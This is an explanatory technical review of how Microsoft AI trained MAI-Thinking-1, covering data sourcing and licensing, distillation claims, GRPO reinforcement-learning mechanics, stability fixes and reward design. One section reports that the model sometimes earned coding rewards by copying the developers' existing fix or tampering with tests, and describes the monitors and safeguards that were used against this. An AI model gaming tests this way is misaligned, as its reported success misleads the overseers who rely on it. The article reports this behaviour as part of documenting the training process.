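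Microsoft AI marked a revised version of the post as updated on 8 June. It now described the data as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade", and had removed both mentions of licensing and the statement about AI-generated content. Suleyman had originally written in his own announcement that Microsoft did not rely on "unlicensed or opaque data", but a similar line in the revised post rules out only "opaque data".

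The post gives no reason for the change, but it followed several days of criticism. On launch day, Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about language models, asked whether Microsoft had really avoided unlicensed web data. After reading the technical report, he concluded that the model had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* made the same criticism. On 5 June, WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not explained how its claim fitted with its use of Common Crawl.

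Microsoft AI kept the new wording when it updated the post again in August. But its *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which dates from the private preview, still calls the data "appropriately licensed".

### How clean the data are

Microsoft licensed some of its data. It acquired books and journals from various providers, partly through direct agreements with publishers, and bought other datasets from third parties. Books and journals make up only 3.1% of the mixture, and Microsoft does not say how much of the rest it licensed. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* describes the pre-training material as primarily licensed, but the mixture gives little support for that, since more than half of it is code and most of the code came from public GitHub repositories.

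Public repositories are not necessarily free to use. Many have open-source licences, which often set conditions such as crediting the author, and others have no licence. Microsoft AI describes filtering the code for quality and removing duplicates and test questions, but does not mention checking licences.

For web pages, Microsoft follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and similar instructions inside individual pages. This system is opt-out, so Microsoft may use a page unless somebody has objected. The Decoder compares this to treating an unlocked door as consent to a break-in. The site's owner may also not own the text, as on a forum where users write the posts. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* points out that Common Crawl's terms give users no rights to the pages it stores, so taking pages from there does not provide permission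 either.

Using a page without a licence is not necessarily illegal. The Decoder expects Microsoft to rely in the United States on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts have not settled how far it covers AI training. According to WinBuzzer, the US Copyright Office's guidance leaves room for fair use, but the Office rejects a blanket exemption for commercial models and considers it relevant how a developer obtained its data. European Union law allows text and data mining in many cases unless the owner has reserved the right, so an opt-out carries more legal weight there.

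Microsoft has a better case on piracy. It blocks piracy sites and excludes those on the US government's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy. This reduces the risk of a claim like the one Anthropic settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* explains that a court had already found that storing pirated books was not fair use, although training on lawfully acquired copies could be. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* goes too far in concluding that the model carries "no exposure" to settlements of this kind, because owners of public web pages and code could still sue.

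### What the data summary adds

When Microsoft opened the model to the public on 12 August, it also published a training data summary for the European market. *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) confirms that Microsoft used Common Crawl, GitHub and Wikipedia, and that the data include copyrighted material. It names the company's crawler as Bingbot, which also collects pages for Bing search. A site owner who blocks Bingbot completely in robots.txt therefore also stops it from crawling those pages for search, though finer instructions inside the pages offer other options.

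According to the summary, Microsoft used data licensed by rights holders or their representatives, as well as private data obtained from other parties, such as data brokers. The summary does not name the suppliers because the agreements are confidential.

The summary does not name the most heavily crawled websites either. It describes them only by type, including blogs, social networks, document-sharing services, scientific publishers, news outlets and online shops, with many based in China or Japan. Microsoft may well be able to trace each document to its source, as it claims, but customers and copyright owners cannot check this. A publisher, for example, cannot tell from the summary whether its site is in the corpus.

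According to the summary, the data Microsoft used after pre-training included conversations from the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft excluded people who had opted out and removed identifying information. It did not use conversations with MAI-Thinking-1 itself.

Some entries are hard to interpret. Microsoft mentions images in describing the public data, although MAI-Thinking-1 handles only text and the summary lists no image data elsewhere. Microsoft also says it collected some datasets as late as July 2026, a month after announcing the model. Either Microsoft trained the model further before the August release, or the date is wrong or refers to something else.

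### Which cut-off date to use

A model's cut-off date tells users roughly when its knowledge ends. The model card gives July 2025. The technical report gives a separate date for each source, and none of them is July 2025:

| Source | Latest data |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub code | June 2025 |
| Web pages | September 2025 |
| PDFs from the web | December 2025 |
| Books and journals | March 2026 |

Microsoft does not explain the difference. July 2025 may be a cautious estimate of when the training data starts to become sparse, since the web has fewer pages about recent events than about older ones. The model may answer correctly about a scientific result from early 2026 but not about a software release from autumn 2025. For anything after mid-2025, users should supply the relevant information rather than rely on the model's training.

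### What "no distillation" covers

In the narrow sense, distillation means training a model to imitate another model's text. Microsoft says it did this only with its own models. It used no synthetic text (text generated by language models for training) in pre-training, but used a good deal afterward, including solutions in mathematics, science and programming. Microsoft says internal versions of its own models wrote the synthetic text that MAI-Thinking-1 trained on directly.

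Other language models still had a part in the process. They helped choose documents, prepare problems and mark answers:

| Task | Language model used |
|---|---|
| Finding similar documents and scoring web pages | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Judging the quality of web pages about code | Qwen3-30B |
| Selecting sections of scientific pages and labelling books | Unnamed |
| Extracting, rewriting and checking science and mathematics problems | Unnamed |
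| Building and rewriting programming tasks | Unnamed |
| Grading work on following instructions and using tools | Internal Microsoft models |
| Judging answers to some science and mathematics problems in training | Unnamed |
| Marking answers on some of the final benchmarks | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The two Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team used them to sort existing text, so MAI-Base-1 was not trained to imitate their writing, but they did affect which text it was trained on. The team used the Qwen embeddings to score its web pages for quality, and discarded most of the English pages as a result.

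The unnamed models had more influence over the later training. For example, they turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and rewrote vague descriptions of programming tasks. This changed the problems MAI-Thinking-1 was given, but reinforcement learning trained it on its own attempts at them, not on their wording. A model that judges answers can have a stronger effect, because training rewards the answers it scores highly. In science and mathematics the judge had little discretion, because it compared the final answer with a known one.

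Other models' output could also have influenced MAI-Thinking-1 through Copilot's conversations. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the logs may contain replies that those models wrote. Microsoft says that it did not train MAI-Thinking-1 to reproduce the logged replies. But it used Copilot conversations to train its reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and it does not say whether that data included the replies.

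In the narrow sense, the claim is consistent with everything Microsoft has published, apart from AI-written text that slipped through the filters. If "no distillation" means that no other company's model influenced the training at all, the claim is false, because the Qwen models helped select the data. So many of the other outside models remain unnamed that it is impossible to judge how much they contributed. The revised launch post's phrase, "without distillation from third-party models", is easier to defend than the keynote's "zero distillation".

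### Was it worth avoiding distillation?

Microsoft argues that a distilled model is harder to steer and less able to improve through long periods of reinforcement learning. It also argues that a developer cannot fully understand or correct a model without knowing what shaped it. Gizmodo's *Microsoft is exploiting legal fears to sell its powerful new AI model* interprets the claim as an appeal to companies worried about copyright disputes.

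The main argument against Microsoft's choice not to distill is cost. Bouchard, in *Microsoft Says MAI-Thinking-1 Was Not Distilled From Another LLM*, calls it slower and more expensive, though he thinks the model's clearer history is valuable to companies that build on it. A distilled model can also be trained further with reinforcement learning, so distillation does not have to limit its final performance.

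Microsoft's own work partly supports this objection. When the team trained fresh copies of its model on reasoning from earlier ones, about a million examples were enough for them to match the earlier model's performance and then continue improving. Imitating Microsoft's own models evidently did not prevent further progress. An outside teacher might be different, but Microsoft AI reports no experiment that compares the two. Its technical case against third-party distillation is therefore untested, and its stronger argument is that it knows more about its model's origins.

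## Training the model to reason by reinforcement learning

Microsoft AI calls its long reinforcement learning runs "climbs". The three climbs that produced the specialist models used different problems and scoring but followed the same recipe.

That recipe had to work on a model with no training in reasoning. To get the first attempts at science and mathematics problems, the team used a short prompt from DeepSeek's R1 paper. The prompt describes an assistant that thinks about a question before answering it, and it ends where the thinking should begin. MAI-Base-1 continued the text, and some of its continuations reached the right answer, which was enough for reinforcement learning to start.

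### Comparing answers to the same problem

The method is a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO needs no critic because it compares several answers to the same problem with each other, which takes much less computing. Microsoft's version has four steps:

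1. The current model writes 128 answers to one problem.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer was than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.

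The advantage of answer *i* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards vary):

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose 32 of the 128 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantage of a correct answer is larger in magnitude because correct answers are rarer, and the group's advantages add up to zero.

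Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. The method relies on large numbers of answers to offset this, since such detours should appear more often in wrong answers.

### Limiting each change

A large change based on one batch of answers can damage the model, so GRPO limits how much each token can contribute. For every token, the software divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability when the answer was written. This ratio, *r*, is 1 if nothing has changed and 2 if the token has become twice as likely. Training then tries to maximise:

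$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\min\Big(r_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The sums cover every token *t* in every answer *i*, and *N* is the total number of tokens. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A token in a correct answer stops contributing once its ratio passes the upper limit, because making it more likely no longer raises *J*, and a token in a wrong answer does so once its ratio falls below the lower limit.

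Microsoft AI made two changes to this formula. The first replaces the fixed upper limit with one that moves during training:

$$\text{lower limit} = 1-\epsilon, \qquad \text{upper limit} = \frac{1}{1-\epsilon} + k$$

With *ε* = 0.6 and *k* = 0, the limits are 0.4 and 2.5, so a token's probability can rise or fall by a factor of 2.5 before the token stops contributing. The value of *k* can rise to 2.5, which raises the upper limit to 5.0.

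The moving limit controls entropy, a measure of how random the model's choice of tokens is. If entropy falls too far, the model writes nearly the same answer all 128 times, leaving little to compare. If it rises too far, the text becomes increasingly random. The upper limit matters only for unlikely tokens, such as one with a probability of 1%, because a token already at 90% can never become 2.5 times as likely. Raising the limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens grow faster, which makes the answers more varied.

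After each training step, the software estimates the average entropy per token and compares it with a target of 0.3, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. It raises *k* by 0.25 if entropy is below the target and lowers *k* by the same amount if entropy is above it, so the upper limit can move from 2.5 to 5.0 in ten steps. The team found that a fixed limit needed careful tuning, and that the more common approach of adding a reward for entropy worked less well.

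The second change adds a limit that the original formula lacks. When a token in a wrong answer has become more likely since the model wrote it, GRPO leaves the ratio unlimited so that training can correct the mistake. But the correction grows with the ratio. If the token's probability was 0.01% when the model wrote it and is now 1%, the ratio is 100, and the token affects the parameters 100 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. A few such tokens can dominate an update. The team saw sudden, very large updates that damaged the model, so it capped all ratios at 50. Tokens above the cap don't affect the update.

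### What earns a reward

The full reward has three parts, one for the task, one for language and one for length:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.25\,R_{\text{len}}$$

The task reward is the grader's score for the answer itself, and the way of grading depends on the climb.

The language reward discourages the model from mixing languages in its chain of thought:

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \max(1 - 0.005\,n,\ 0)$$

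Here *n* is the number of non-English words, so a chain of thought with 200 of them loses the whole reward. As the answers got longer, non-English words began to appear, and training became less stable when they did. The term was therefore meant to improve stability as well as readability.

The length penalty depends on how hard the problem is:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \rho \times \frac{\text{length of the answer}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

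The pass rate, *ρ*, is the share of the model's answers to the problem that are correct. If an answer is 32,000 tokens long and the maximum is 64,000, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10 on an easy problem with a pass rate of 80%, but by only 0.0125 on a hard one with a pass rate of 10%. The penalty therefore encourages short answers on problems the model can already solve, and barely discourages long answers on the others.

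These weights make correctness count most. When the task reward is 1 or 0, even the worst possible correct answer, one that reaches the length limit and is full of foreign words, scores about 0.8, while a short wrong answer in perfect English scores about 0.5.

### Choosing problems and answer lengths

A problem is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. The advantages for different numbers of correct answers show why:

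| Correct answers out of 128 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.27 | −0.09 |
| 13 | +2.97 | −0.34 |
| 32 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 64 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 102 | +0.50 | −1.98 |
| 127 | +0.09 | −11.27 |

The team trained only on problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, or 13 to 102 correct answers out of 128. If only one answer is correct, nearly all the learning depends on that attempt, which may have been a lucky guess. If all 128 are correct, they earn the same task reward, so their total rewards differ only because of length and language. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would then turn these small differences into large advantages.

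Writing 128 answers and then discarding them takes a lot of computation, so the model first writes 16. If none of them is correct, or more than 12 are, the software drops the problem after using an eighth of the computation. This check is rough, because a model that solves a problem a tenth of the time still has about a 19% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong.

The team also limited the length of the answers, starting at 8,000 tokens and doubling the limit in stages to 128,000. Early in training, a model rarely makes good use of a long chain of thought, so a high limit would mostly lead to rambling. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report this in *Ring-Zero*, where they trained two models from Ant Group in a similar way. On the smaller one, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely improved the rewards.

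Microsoft set the length penalty relative to the maximum length, so each doubling of the maximum halved the penalty on an answer of a given length. The team removed the penalty in the final stage.

### Separate chips for writing and learning

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, because a model has to produce an answer one token at a time but can learn from all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 Nvidia GB300 chips to generate answers and 768 to train the model on them.

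The team built software called Rocket to coordinate the two groups of chips. A central controller hands out problems, and worker programs request the answers, run any tools the model calls, grade the results and calculate the advantages. The controller then sends the finished groups of answers to the learning chips. With thousands of chips writing answers, some fail regularly, so Rocket sends interrupted requests to another server instead of stopping the run.

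The two groups of chips work at the same time, because if the learning chips waited for every answer, a single one of 128,000 tokens could hold up all the rest. But this means the model has changed by the time a long answer is finished. Rocket sends new parameters to the writing chips after every five training steps, and it discards any answer from a model more than eight versions (40 steps) old. Long answers are the most out of date, and they tend to belong to the hardest problems. At the longer length limits, the team made each training step 10% smaller to compensate.

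Sending out the model's 962 billion parameters is a large task because they take up about 1.9 terabytes, at two bytes each, and the two groups of chips divide them up differently. At the start of a job, Rocket computes which pieces each chip needs and where to get them, then reuses that plan for every update.

### How a run fails

A failing run can look healthy for a long time before its scores drop suddenly and do not recover. Restarting from a copy of the model saved just before the drop often doesn't help, because the damage builds up in the parameters many steps earlier.

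Early in the project, the usual cause was a small numerical disagreement between two programs. Microsoft used SGLang, an open-source program, to write the answers, and its own program, YOLO, to learn from them. Both run the same model, but they do the arithmetic in a different order, which changes how the results are rounded. In bf16, the 16-bit number format that Microsoft used, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Chips usually keep more digits while they add, which makes the real differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The two programs then assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so the ratio *r* is wrong even before the model has changed.

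Mixture-of-experts models make this much worse. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which of them processes the token, and the results may then differ a lot. Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then passed the same text through a training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

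They also found that in one training run, after 60 steps, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens, and the run collapsed. Their solution was routing replay, which records the experts used for each token when the model writes an answer and makes the training program use the same ones. With replay, the probabilities differed by that much for fewer than 0.01% of tokens. None of the runs with replay collapsed during the experiments, and training took about 3% longer.

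Microsoft adopted routing replay and used bf16 in both programs, which produced smaller differences than the lower-precision formats it tried. Replay requires storing a record of the experts chosen for each token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework that offers replay as an option, reports that replaying these records adds little overhead but carrying them adds much more. MAI-Thinking-1 makes 312 expert choices per token (8 in each of 39 layers). At two bytes per choice, the record for a 128,000-token answer takes about 80 megabytes.

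The team also replayed a second kind of choice. When the model writes an answer, it picks each token only from the most likely candidates, which together make up 97% of the probability. At first, the learning program included all 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and runs could collapse within a few steps. The team solved the problem by making the learning program exclude the same tokens as the writing program.

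### Restarting from saved reasoning

When a run collapsed, the team recovered its progress through self-distillation. They collected correct answers the model had written during the run, including the chains of thought, and trained a fresh copy of the mid-trained model to imitate them. The copy learned the reasoning from text, so it didn't inherit the damaged parameters. Reinforcement learning then continued from the copy.

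The team used self-distillation to carry progress over to new base models, replace the original prompt with the model's normal chat format, and filter out answers that had earned their reward by cheating. As the software improved, the team needed self-distillation less often for repairs.

Microsoft AI tested which answers to use:

- Using many more than the million or so needed to match the earlier model made the copy's answers too uniform, which left less room for reinforcement learning to improve them.
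- Answers from several late stages of a run worked better than answers from the final model alone, probably because they were more varied. Answers from very early stages made the copy worse.
- For the same number of tokens, more problems were better than more answers to each problem.
- Answers chosen at random worked better than the shortest ones.
- Including wrong answers made little difference. The team had plenty of correct ones, so it used only those.

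The copy could also lose its ability to handle long documents, particularly if the saved answers came from a stage with a low length limit. Mixing in some of the mid-training data prevented this. To keep the copy's answers varied, the team used a high dropout rate, randomly switching off 15% of the network during training.

Tang and colleagues made the opposite choice, keeping the shortest correct answer to each problem and having the model cut out anything redundant. Their next model was more concise and scored 88.1% on the 2026 AIME competition, up from 84.2%. But their first stage had encouraged long answers and had no length penalty, so they had more to trim. They also did not compare the shortest answers with randomly chosen ones, so their result does not contradict Microsoft's.

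### What other laboratories do about instability

Other laboratories had described the same problem before Microsoft published its recipe. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains why mixture-of-experts models are so vulnerable to it. Differences between the two programs and out-of-date answers both change which experts process a token, so each problem adds to the other. Researchers agree much less on what to do beyond matching the experts.

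For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek ignored below-average answers if the model had changed too much since writing them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a stricter filter that drops any data that differs too much from what the current model would write, and treats the rest as if the current model had written it. It also reports that models whose routers strongly favour the experts they pick can be trained without routing replay.

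*Ring-Zero* is the closest comparison because its larger model also has about a trillion parameters and learned to reason without examples from another model. Tang and colleagues used 320 Nvidia H200 chips and 16 answers per problem. In tests on a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, training with the standard method collapsed within about 800 steps. Calculating the ratio directly between the two programs' probabilities kept training stable. Training also collapsed without a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model. Microsoft's formula has no such penalty. Tang and colleagues dropped theirs after self-distillation, which suggests that it matters most at the start.

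Two papers raise doubts about parts of Microsoft's approach. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested limits and filters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned from answers 12 steps out of date, and found that these measures sometimes delayed a collapse but did not reliably prevent one. Microsoft accepts answers up to 40 steps old, though many will be fresher, and its model and batches are far larger. *PR2* (2026) points out that replay keeps using the router's old choices after the router has changed. It instead predicts how the router will change and uses the predicted choices from the start. The mismatch between old and current choices should matter more for older answers.

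Microsoft's best evidence for its changes is that the model kept improving for thousands of training steps. It does not report tests that measure how much each change contributed, so another developer could not tell from the report which ones are essential.

### How the reasoning changed

Microsoft AI published extracts from weaker and stronger versions of the model working on the same problems. One problem, from the 2024 AIME, asks for the sum of three values of a number *k* that meet a certain condition. The weaker version guessed 40, 152 and 512 by combining numbers in the question, and answered 704. The stronger version derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, checked each against the condition, ruled out 512 and gave the correct answer, 240. In another extract, the stronger version found a contradiction in its own argument and tested it on a grid with a single square. Microsoft chose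 these examples, so they do not show how common the change was.

Tang and colleagues measured a similar change in their own model. They tracked how often it solved a problem on the first attempt and how often at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeded. Both rates rose at first, but then the 1,024-attempt rate levelled off while the first-attempt rate kept rising, which means that training had stopped extending the kinds of problems the model could solve and was making it more reliable on those it could already solve. They conclude that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical ideas that are missing from the pre-training data. If that also holds for MAI-Thinking-1, the large share of code, science and mathematics in its pre-training mattered as much to its reasoning as reinforcement learning did.

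## Training three specialists and merging them

Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately so that it could develop them in parallel: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Huang (2026), in *Microsoft's Approach to LLM*, calls this reason "mundane and correct" but sees a risk that the merged model, though good in all three areas, will be somewhat weaker in each than the specialist was.

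### Science and mathematics problems with checkable answers

The science and mathematics training run was the longest of the three. It needed millions of problems with answers that software could check. The team collected the problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, forum discussions, competition archives and outside suppliers.

A textbook may put an exercise at the end of a chapter and its answer hundreds of pages later. The team's software turns scanned pages into text, removes pages without scientific content and rebuilds the structure of chapters and numbered exercises. A language model marks the questions and answers. The software then uses the numbering and the meaning of the text to find candidate answers for each question, and a language model picks the best match and checks it.

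Of the problems, 10.6% were multiple-choice questions and 33.3% were proofs. Neither works well for training, because a model can guess the right option, and checking a proof takes a strong AI judge. The team had a language model rewrite both kinds as questions with a definite answer. For example, "Prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²" could become "What do the first *n* odd numbers add up to?" The model rewrote each problem three times, and the team dropped any problem on which the three attempts did not agree. For the rewritten proofs, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

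The team measured difficulty by having four models of different strengths attempt each problem several times. If even the strongest model rarely succeeded, the problem might be very hard or the answer key might be wrong. The team then gave an AI judge that model's most common answer and the official answer in random order, and dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer. This catches wrong answer keys, but it can also remove a good problem when the judge makes the same mistake as the model.

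The finished collection has more than 5 million problems, including over 550,000 in the most difficult part. Mathematics accounts for 58.5%, physics for 13.2% and chemistry for 10.9%.

Competitive programming needed a separate process because programs are checked by running them on test cases, which textbooks rarely supply. The team gathered 160,000 problems from selected sources and suppliers, and confirmed that a reference solution to each passed all its tests. The problems also limit running time and memory, so a program can give correct answers and still fail.

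### Turning pull requests into coding tasks

The second specialist learned to work as an agent, acting in steps and seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. For software engineering, it had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each attempt took place in a fresh container, an isolated software environment with the project and its dependencies already installed. At the end, a grader scored the whole attempt, so all its steps shared the same advantage.

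The tasks came from pull requests on GitHub. A pull request that fixed a bug contains most of what an exercise needs: a description of the problem, the code before and after the fix, and often new tests. But few were usable:

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | |
| Suitable candidates | 4.87 million | 4.8% |
| Project built in a container | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
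| Usable test signal | 745,452 | 35.8% |
| Verified in the training system | 265,617 | 35.6% |

To be a candidate, a pull request had to be accepted into the project, change fewer than 15 files, include both code and tests, and link to a report of the problem. An AI agent then read the project and wrote instructions for installing it in a container. More than half of these builds failed, often because of other software the project depended on.

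Language model tokens limited the speed of this work more than processors did. With a capacity of 12 million tokens a minute, the pipeline produced about 20 tasks a minute that passed grading, or one per 600,000 tokens. At that rate, 745,452 tasks would take about 26 days.

The team ran the last check in the system used for training. An empty answer had to fail and the original developers' fix had to pass, several times in a row. Some correct fixes failed here because the training system had stricter limits on time, memory or network access. The team also dropped tasks whose tests gave different results on different runs. The remaining tasks came from 94,044 projects, fewer than three per project on average, so a small group of projects was unlikely to dominate the training.

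A task could pass all these checks and still be unfair, because some descriptions said little more than "fix things" while the tests required something specific. Another agent therefore compared each description with the project and the tests, and rewrote the poor ones without giving away the solution. Many rejected projects ran well but had vague descriptions or too few tests, so the team reused them by generating new problems and tests.

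### One task from bug report to hidden tests

Microsoft AI published extracts of the model's reasoning about a bug in a Java library that assembles programs from components. The library generates some code, including a call to the function `isAddBeanFor` with a list of types that a component belongs to. According to the bug report, the list wrongly included types that were not public. Java code cannot use a non-public type from another package (a named group of files), so generated code that does so will not compile.

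A bug like this becomes a training task in four steps:

1. The pipeline restores the project to its state just before the fix and separates the developers' change into new code and new tests.
2. It runs the tests twice, once with only the new tests added and once with the fix as well. Tests that fail and then pass will show whether the bug is gone. Tests that pass both times will show whether anything else has broken.
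3. The model receives the problem description and the old project, without the new tests. It searches the files, edits them and can run the tests already there.
4. When the model stops, the grader adds the hidden tests and runs them. The bug's tests must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass.

Microsoft does not show the hidden tests for this bug. A suitable test would define a component based on a non-public class and check that the generated list omits that class.

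A weaker version of the model soon noticed that the code collecting the types did not check whether they were public. It then worked through neighbouring code by trial and error and left an edge case unsolved. A stronger version looked for where the list of types came from. It found that another part of the library, which handles components created in a different way, used the same list, so a fix at the source would cover both.

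In other extracts, which Microsoft also selected, the stronger versions read more of a project before changing it and ran its unit tests (small tests of individual parts) afterwards. One weaker version spent several steps trying to match the tabs and spaces in a file so that its edit would go through.

### When the model earned rewards without solving the task

Tests check only the result, so the model sometimes earned the reward without working out a fix. It found the developers' existing fix, which was easy because the projects were public, or it interfered with the tests.

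The team restricted or switched off network access, removed every part of a project's history that came after the bug, and, before grading, restored any test files the model had changed. A language model monitored the attempts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. The team could also filter out cheating during self-distillation.

Microsoft AI acknowledges some kinds of tampering remain hard to prevent. It does not report how often the model cheated or how much of this the monitor missed, so it is unclear how much of the reward in this climb went to real fixes.

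### Practice with other tools

Office work involves more varied tools than programming does, so the same specialist also trained on simulated business services such as scheduling, stock management and customer support. Each task consists of a request, a set of tools, a database in a known starting state and a grader. The model might have to move a customer's flight to the next day, and the grader would check that the database contains the new booking and not the old one. Many of these environments have more than 50 tools, and the model has to choose the right ones.

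People designed some of the environments. For the rest, the team gave a language model pipeline a plain description of a service, and the pipeline created the tools, wrote the code behind them and filled the database. It then picked a likely sequence of tool calls, wrote a request that would require that sequence, and ran the calls to verify the task. This produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks.

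Some tasks include tools the model does not need, to discourage unnecessary calls. The graders also reward efficiency, such as making independent calls at the same time and not repeating calls.

### The claim of 8 million environments

On its model card, Microsoft AI advertises strong software engineering performance and says it trained the model with "8M+ RLE environments". RLE stands for reinforcement learning environment, which the speaker in Microsoft AI's keynote described as a training gym for AI. The card has no breakdown of the figure. Microsoft AI repeats the figure in the August catalogue entry, again in a point about coding.

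If the number refers only to coding, it is hard to reconcile with the technical report. It is 30 times the number of verified tasks and exceeds the 4.87 million candidates. To reach it, the team would have needed to generate about 7.7 million more coding problems, nearly four for every project it managed to build. That is possible, but Microsoft doesn't say how many coding problems it generated.

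The number makes more sense as a count of all training tasks. The 5 million science and mathematics problems, 160,000 competitive programming problems, 265,617 coding tasks and 130,000 tool-use tasks add up to about 5.6 million. Generated coding problems and the prompts for helpfulness and safety could supply the other 2.4 million. But most of these "environments" would then be single questions with an answer key. For tool use, the technical report distinguishes environments from tasks, counting 150 environments that contain 130,000 tasks.

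For comparisons with other coding models, 265,617 is the better figure. These tasks fit Microsoft AI's launch-post description of verified environments that run reliably and use real test suites for grading. The number is also similar in size to the "hundreds of thousands" of environments in GitHub Copilot that Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) credits with improving a later, smaller model.

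### Scoring answers that have no key

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. To train the helpfulness and safety specialist, the team combined three kinds of score.

The first came from a reward model, a version of MAI-Base-1 trained to predict how people would rate an answer from 1 to 5. All its training ratings came from human annotators. It reads several answers to the same request together, which makes its scores easier to compare, but it writes the scores one after another, and those after the first are less reliable. The team therefore runs it once for each answer, rotating the order so that each answer comes first once. With answers A, B, C and D, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Only the first score from each run counts, and the reward is the probability that this score is a 5:

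$$R_{\text{RM}}(y_i) = P(s_i = 5 \mid y_i \text{ comes first})$$

If the reward model gives an answer a 60% chance of a top rating, its reward is 0.6. Using this probability separates good answers more finely than whole-number ratings would.

The second kind of score came from AI judges, which are language models that grade an answer against written criteria. The team can change the criteria immediately, whereas changing the reward model requires collecting more human ratings.

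The team used simple programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as "use fewer than 10 words". These checks were harder to game than the other scores and made training more stable. They also helped correct the AI judges' bias towards longer and more heavily formatted answers. For each request, the team worked out a range of acceptable lengths and penalised answers outside it. A plain reward for brevity could have taught the model to give answers too short to be useful.

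### Ranking rewards instead of adding them

These scores use different scales, so adding them can give the wrong result. Suppose a user asks for a single paragraph. Answer A is one paragraph and gets 1 for following the instruction and 2 for quality. Answer B is more than one paragraph and gets 0 and 4. B's total is 4 and A's is 3, so training on the totals would teach the model to ignore the instruction.

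For some requests, the team instead ranks the rewards by importance. The model writes a group of answers, and the less important reward counts only if every answer in the group has the same score on the more important one:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} R_i^{\text{main}} & \text{if the main scores in the group differ} \\ R_i^{\text{second}} & \text{if they are all equal} \end{cases}$$

In the example, only A follows the instruction to write a single paragraph, so A wins regardless of quality. If both had followed it, the higher-quality response would win. The formula never adds the two scores, so their scales no longer need to match.

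The drawback is that the model learns nothing about quality from a group in which only some answers follow the instruction. How often this happens depends on what counts as a tie. For instructions that need judgement, the team averages several verdicts from an AI judge, and these averages are rarely exactly equal. Microsoft AI does not say whether it treats near-ties as ties.

For other requests, an answer has to reach a minimum on the more important score before the remaining scores count. The team uses this method for safety.

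Experts and a language model pipeline produced the training requests for following instructions. The requests cover more than 40 subject areas and include long conversations in which the user adds, changes or withdraws instructions. Some contain conflicting instructions from the user, the application developer and the platform operator, so that the model learns whose take priority.

### Honesty and style

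A model that is penalized for every factual error can avoid penalties by making fewer claims. The honesty reward therefore depends on both whether an answer is correct and how confidently the model states it. Confident correct answers receive the highest reward and hesitant correct ones receive less. Declining to answer is neutral, and confident errors receive the largest penalty.

Microsoft does not publish the values, but invented ones show how such a reward works. Suppose that a confident answer earns +1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, and a hesitant answer earns +0.5 or −0.5. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the average rewards are:

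$$\text{Confident: } p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

$$\text{Hesitant: } 0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5$$

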